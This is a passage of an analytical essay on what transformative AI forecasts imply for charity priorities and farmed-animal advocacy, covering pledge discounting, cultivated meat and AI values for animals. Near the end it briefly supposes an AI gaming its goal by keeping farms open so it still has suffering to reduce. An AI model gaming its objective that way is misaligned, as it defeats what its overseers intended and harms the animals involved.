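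The debate continues. In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* collected responses to DiGiovanni, and *The Train to Arbitraryland* objected that he leaves it unclear when our understanding becomes too vague to trust. His test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details, which is reasonable, but such dependence is probably a matter of degree. A plan for the next three years leaves much less to fill in than a plan for an economy run by superintelligence.

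None of this automatically favours work with near-term results. Bednets are about as near-term as charity gets, and they are Greaves's example of the problem. According to DiGiovanni, the practical lesson depends on where his argument goes wrong:

- If we may set aside the effects we are clueless about, near-term work looks best.
- If we should always form a best guess about all the consequences, we should choose whatever looks best after considering as many of them as possible, including very speculative ones.
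- If some cautious actions escape the problem, it may be best to save resources until the situation is clearer.

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, there is no impartial case for any of these options. Saving, for instance, means giving up whatever the money could have done now, and a future self may spend it badly. He says he is relatively confused about the argument's first premise and part of its second.

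Dickens's concession fits the first of these replies. People who leave AI out of their priorities because it is too unpredictable can accept that it will affect their work, as long as they believe it is acceptable to ignore effects they cannot assess. That belief is a principle about how to make decisions, so no forecast of nanotechnology could settle whether it is true.

### Options that do well whichever technologies arrive

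titotal's comment makes no recommendation, but the constraints view does suggest one. People who cannot tell which technologies will arrive should favour options that do well whichever ones do. The table compares two specialised forms of preparation with a general one.

| Preparation | If nanotechnology arrives first | If digital minds arrive first | If neither arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| For nanotechnology | 9 | 0 | 0 |
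| For digital minds | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| General | 4 | 4 | 4 |

General preparation never gives the best result when a technology arrives, but specialising does better on average only if the chosen technology has more than a 44% chance of coming first. At 14%, the success rate Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, specialising would be worth only about 1.3 units on average. Even under the constraints view, some specialised work could be justified if the stakes were much higher. If preparing for nanotechnology were worth 90 units instead of 9, a 5% chance of it coming first would be enough to justify specialising in it.

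MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster change than titotal probably does, but they reach a similar conclusion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they write that most coming technological developments may be ones nobody has imagined. They therefore recommend improving decisions in general, for instance with AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts. They would also change the rules that stop many civil servants from using the best AI on sensitive work. Such measures could help people respond to a new weapon, a new kind of mind or something nobody has thought of. They could also help a government pursue bad aims more effectively.

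Another approach is to avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in the same Forethought series as *Persistent Path-Dependence*, suggests delaying large-scale resource extraction in space and the settlement of other star systems. If self-replicating probes never work, a ban on launching them would do almost no harm. The series, *Better Futures*, also proposes explicitly temporary commitments, which would let people change course once they knew more.

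Money and staff that can move quickly between projects also keep options open, but only if there is time to use them. Under Dickens's timetable, a charity that waited for certainty might find that the important decisions had already been made, or that its savings no longer bought anything useful. Flexible resources are most valuable if the change is large but slow enough for people to see which technologies are coming.

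People can also decide in advance what would make them change their plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A charity could use such a sign without knowing when it would appear or which inventions would follow. The sign would have to appear early enough to leave time for new work, and the charity would have to decide beforehand which projects to stop when it did.

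## What the views imply for work on farmed animals

Animal advocates already had some advice about a very strange future when Dickens wrote his post. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) had come out in July 2025. Anima International, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals, commissioned West to write it, and Lizka joined him in her own time. Both mostly think about AI, and neither works on animal welfare. They spent two or three days on the review and call their conclusions best guesses.

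### Two eras

Lizka and West expect roughly as much upheaval as Dickens does. They think little about the world will be the same by about 2035, and they see a decent chance that, in some relevant way, it will change more by 2030 than it has since 1800. But they concluded that radical changes to animal advocacy were not yet warranted.

They split the future into two periods. In the *normal era*, the world is still recognisable, and advocates can plan from trends they know. In the *transformed era*, AI has changed so much that today's institutions and assumptions may no longer apply. A campaign that works in the normal era may achieve nothing in the transformed one. For example, a company may promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but after the transformation the company, cages or eggs may no longer exist.

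They therefore advise advocates to count what a project achieves before the transformation and treat its later effects as worth roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to think those effects would last and do good. They argue that the possibility of helping a huge number of future animals is not reason enough, because the project could about as easily harm them.

They expect a very strange world but, like Özden, doubt that present projects can predictably affect it, so they recommend modest changes. Their recommendations are mostly ordinary work that brings results soon, along with some research into what might last.

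Dickens praised the review and repeats some of its advice, but Lizka and West are more favourable than he is to short-lived projects. For example, he criticised AI training for charity staff, which they thought promising as long as it brought benefits quickly. A workshop that saves a charity more time in its first year than it takes up is worth running even if AI makes it useless by the third.

Lizka and West acknowledge that two eras may be too few. Farming might change sooner or later than everything else, and some communities might stay much as they are, as the Amish have. AI might also be "a huge deal, but not utterly transformative", which would give advocates powerful tools in a world they could still predict. In *What success looks like for animals*, Masterson describes many hopeful possibilities of this kind, such as cheaper meat substitutes and better research on animal minds, and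 thinks most may not require AGI. Dickens sees no plausible middle ground, so he would not plan for it.

### How long a pledge stays relevant

The review's main numerical example is a cost-effectiveness estimate of Anima International's work in Poland. The estimate included the chance that companies' welfare pledges would stop mattering, and assumed they would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West drew an alternative curve that takes more account of AI, which reduced the median to nine years. They consider their curve oversimplified, but feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

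They loosely describe the discount as "10% per year". If a pledge had a constant 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year, the chance that it still mattered after *t* years would be 0.9 to the power *t*. That chance would fall to half after:

*t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

This is sooner than the nine-year median they report for their curve. The table compares the constant 10% rate with constant rates that would produce medians of nine and 37 years.

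| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Median | Still relevant after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37 years | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 7.4% | 9 years | 68% | 46% | 21% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 35% | 12% |

However, nine years is the average number of full years a pledge would survive at 10% a year, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on adds up to nine. The constant rate and their curve may therefore be closer to each other than the medians suggest.

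A constant rate doesn't fit every forecast of AGI. Someone confident of a transformation in the mid-2030s should expect a pledge to last until 2030 but not until 2040. Lizka and West also suggest a cruder rule of ignoring everything a project achieves after ten years. Under that rule, a project that first helps animals in year 15 is worth nothing, while at a constant rate of 10% a year it keeps 21% of its value.

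Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for work on farmed animals, asked why anyone should discount the later effects to almost nothing. He imagined six versions of 2050 and asked whether a McDonald's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs would still matter in each. The pledge would not matter if no physical humans were left, if people ate completely different food, or if they no longer wanted McDonald's. It would matter if McDonald's survived a radical change, if AGI turned out to be like the internet, or if AGI never came. Bollard did not think the first three were obviously more likely than the last three.

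West replied that a world in which a McDonald's has no human staff would already be very strange. Companies today feel justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rise by 40%, so he argued that robot managers in a new global order would have an even better excuse. He also expected someone in that world to find a more profitable method than caging hens, possibly a crueller one.

Dickens assigned probabilities to the scenarios on Bollard's list. He gave 65% to a world without physical humans, mostly because he thought there was a 50% chance that everyone would die. He gave 15% to completely different food, 15% to no AGI, and very little to the rest. On these figures, the pledge has a 15–20% chance of still mattering in 2050, assuming nothing else makes it obsolete. A constant 10% annual discount from 2025 would leave only about 7% of its value by then, so even Dickens's forecast supports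 a discount rate slightly below 10% a year. He agreed with Bollard that advocates should not discount near-term work to nothing.

Discounting reduces the value of two equally fast campaigns by the same proportion, so it changes priorities only when some projects produce benefits sooner than others. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, calculated the effect for the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter. He estimated that a donation takes about 1.6 years to produce a working stunner. If he would otherwise count ten years of benefits, counting only those within ten years of the donation leaves 84% of the value, and counting only those within five years leaves 34%.

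Harris (2025) writes in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. On Grilo's assumptions, a campaign that took four years would keep 60% of its value with a ten-year limit, but only 10% with a five-year limit. The shrimp project's speed therefore gives it an advantage, which grows as the expected date of transformation gets closer.

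### Cultivated meat as a test case

If AGI made cheap meat without animals, advocates might not need most of their present campaigns. McKay lists seven conditions for AGI to "solve" cultivated meat:

1. Somebody, or the AGI itself, makes it a priority.
2. AGI solves the remaining scientific problems.
3. Factories can produce the meat cheaply in large quantities.
4. Regulators approve it much faster, or lose their role.
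5. Governments reverse their bans.
6. Consumers choose it.
7. All of this happens soon enough to help animals.

If the seven conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, there would be only a 21% chance that all of them held, but they are unlikely to be independent. One reader pointed out that governments might also impose bans and reverse them several times before policy settled. Dickens expects superintelligence to remove most of the obstacles at once.

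The AI of 2026 seems to help with some of these conditions much more than others. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reviews the available tools and what they could do over the next five years, assuming no AGI. AI can help to design the liquid that feeds the cells, for example by choosing the 100 most informative of 1,000 possible experiments. But companies keep their data secret, and conventional meat producers can use the same tools with more data and money. Rethink Priorities found no sign that AI was already helping to overturn bans or win over consumers, and doubted that it would do much about the bans within five years.

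That supports McKay's distinction between technical and political obstacles, at least for AI that people direct. It does not refute Dickens, who is discussing AI that could replace politicians. Rethink Priorities accept that if transformative AI came soon, it could make their analysis irrelevant.

How well the bans would survive AGI depends partly on why they exist. American state legislators passed their bans despite federal approval of the product. *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi, 2026) attributes these bans largely to economic protectionism, but also to deeper cultural anxieties. If AGI left almost nobody earning a living from work, farmers might have less reason to defend the laws that protect their income. But losing their jobs would not necessarily change the minds of people who find meat from a steel tank disturbing.

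Even if today's lobbies lose their power after AGI, as Dickens expects, some of the laws they wanted might remain, because someone has to repeal them or stop enforcing them. The European Union could become an important example. Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat, Romania's Senate has approved a ban, and France and Austria have called for a moratorium or tighter rules. A commenter under McKay's post pointed out that four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block EU legislation. Another doubted that governments could keep protecting a more expensive and more polluting industry for decades.

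In a comment on Dickens's post, Hazo objected that if AGI is aligned, people will still be around and may have much the same tastes as before. Many shoppers already want animal products to seem natural and think cultivated meat is weird and gross. Hazo considered this distaste more likely than political opposition to make cultivated meat fail.

Michael St Jules had made a similar point in a comment on the review. He suspected that tastes and values change mainly as new generations replace old ones, so ten years would be too short for a dramatic shift. If technology let people live much longer, their habits might last longer too.

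Some of McKay's readers doubted that shoppers would care how a company made its meat if it looked and tasted the same and cost less. This is plausible for people who care mainly about taste and price, but even a perfect copy would not satisfy someone who specifically wants meat from an animal that has lived. *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, a spring 2026 essay by a fundraiser for animal charities, warns advocates not to underestimate how many people want this.

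Dickens said factory farming would end. Hazo's argument is better evidence that people would keep farming animals than that they would keep factory farming them. Someone who wants natural meat probably also wants the animals to live outdoors, and a society that AI had made rich could afford that. Traditional farms could then survive after factory farming ended, which would make both Hazo and Dickens right. People would still kill animals for food, and might eat more of them as they got richer.

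The three views of technology lead to different expectations. The second and third rows of the table apply general arguments from titotal and from Narayanan and Kapoor to cultivated meat.

| View | Technology | Bans | Eating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid arrival | Cheap cultivated meat, or something better, within years of AGI | Today's politics loses its force | Depend on who or what controls AGI |
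| Constraints | May arrive late, disappoint, or lose to another protein | Hard to foresee | Hard to foresee |
| Normal technology | Improves as AI helps researchers | Change at the usual pace of politics | Change over decades |

The constraints view is the least specific, but it suggests that advocates should not assume cultivated meat will be the product that replaces farming. One of McKay's readers mentioned proteins from fungus, bacteria, leaves and seaweed, as well as meat substitutes that AGI might design to taste better than meat.

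### What advocates could do

Harris thinks fast welfare reforms are a reasonable choice for people who expect transformative AI soon but doubt they can influence what follows, though he is less optimistic about the reforms himself. He fears that if advocates concentrate on reforms with immediate benefits, they will be less likely to have ended factory farming by the time transformative AI arrives. He thinks abolition would matter far more in the long run than several years of reduced suffering. Lizka and West would ask why abolition should still affect the world after the transformation, and that question is harder to answer than Harris suggests.

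Another option is to save money for later. In *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem*, Bella estimates an over 20% chance that transformative AI will provide a "technological roadmap" to clean meat within 15 years. She thinks it would make work against factory farming perhaps 2–10 times as cost-effective, and that the movement should therefore invest now and spend later.

At exactly 20%, and before any investment returns, waiting 15 years would multiply the expected value of a donation by 1.2–2.8. But if there were also a 10% chance each year that the donation became useless, only 21% of that value would remain, so the multiplier would be at most about 0.6. Bella's advice therefore depends on transformative AI making advocates' work more effective, but Lizka and West expect it to make much of that work obsolete.

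Advocates could also try to make AI systems care about animals. They might persuade developers to mention animals in the documents that guide an AI's training, or write tests that measure how an AI's answers would affect animals. Lizka and West have several doubts about this. Companies may train later systems in completely different ways, so changes made now might not carry over. Competition might also matter more than values, as it does for farmers today. Farmers who avoid cruel but cheaper methods struggle to stay in business.

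Well-meant values could also do harm. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right not to be genetically modified in certain ways. If an AI enforced that right permanently, it might stop people from modifying farmed animals so that they feel less pain.

Dickens answered a related worry, that an AI told to reduce the suffering of farmed animals might keep farms open so that it would still have suffering to reduce. He thought an AI capable of such a misunderstanding would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. His answer does not address West's example, in which the AI understands the rule but the rule is bad. Lizka and West would rather give AI general concern for others than detailed rules about hens, though they would leave even that work mostly to people already well placed to do it.

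They also recommend looking beyond farms. They expect some new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They admit that nostalgia might keep some farms going, which is close to what Hazo expects. But most of the animals left would exist because people were attached to them or to nature, so they think, as Dickens does, that work aimed at the transformed era should probably focus on wild animals.

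Lizka and West's highest priority for research is preventing harmful lock-ins. Their example is a rule that instructs the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced a rule like this indefinitely, farms might go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. An international agreement to protect "historical practices" could have a similar effect. They did not find any concrete projects to fund, though they had barely looked.

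Harris quotes a warning that an EU-wide ban on cultivated meat could last for decades, and Rethink Priorities recommend preventing further bans whether or not AI makes much difference to the technology. Opposing a ban looks useful on the normal-technology view and worth considering on the constraints view, since cultivated meat might succeed. On Dickens's view, this work is probably wasted unless a ban survives AGI.

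Dickens's first choice is to campaign for a pause in AI development, although he is not very confident about it and is still working out how to make the case. Animal advocates already know how to run campaigns, and some have moved into the pause movement. A commenter under McKay's post also argued that advocates will probably have no power after AGI and can't yet tell whether it would be good for animals, so they need more time to find out how to make it good.

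A pause would also extend the normal era, and if AGI would end factory farming by default, every year of delay would mean another year of factory farming. Dickens has a strong reply if he is right that there is a 50% chance of everyone dying, but people who think the danger is much smaller may think the delay would do too much harm. A long pause would at least make ordinary reforms more valuable, because companies would have longer to carry out their welfare pledges.

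### What the field has done since

Advocates have had some small successes with AI companies and regulators. In 2025 Anima International helped get a line about risks to non-human welfare into the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI. Anthropic's constitution for its AI system Claude includes the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among the values to consider. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* points out that this mention is one line in an 84-page document from one company.

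The same essay counts only one small organisation working directly on AI's treatment of animals, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which moved to Mexico because it could not afford the rent elsewhere. More money was becoming available by then. Besides the $300,000 pool that Dickens criticised, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced a round of $2–4 million for animal welfare. The funding platform Manifund had set up the Falcon Fund and was looking for donors. The fund's proposed projects included tests of how AI systems treat animals, model text for AI constitutions, and an organisation to watch how the farming industry uses AI.

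The essay argues that the field was held back because it built a community before it had concrete projects. Lizka and West had also advised against building a mass movement around AI and animals. The essay also expresses scepticism about training existing charity staff, which puts it closer to Dickens than to the funders of the $300,000 pool.

Organisations are still recruiting and teaching people. Rethink Priorities have offered 3–6 months of funding to potential founders of new projects, including ones on AI alignment and governance for animals. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* (2026) includes a table of 96 papers, videos and other sources for newcomers. An eight-week course from Sentient Futures, due to begin on 19 October 2026, covers advocacy in the age of transformative AI in one week, and livestock technology, meat substitutes and communication with animals in others.

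Conventional campaigns are also preparing to grow. In *The animal welfare movement could scale fast*, the EA Animal Welfare Fund reports an influx of money and asks advocates for ambitious plans to use more. The first of its planned calls for proposals is for cage-free work. This work fits Lizka and West's advice only if the hens leave their cages soon enough. A pledge that a company carries out in 2028 could do years of good before their ten-year limit, but one due in 2040 would do none by then.
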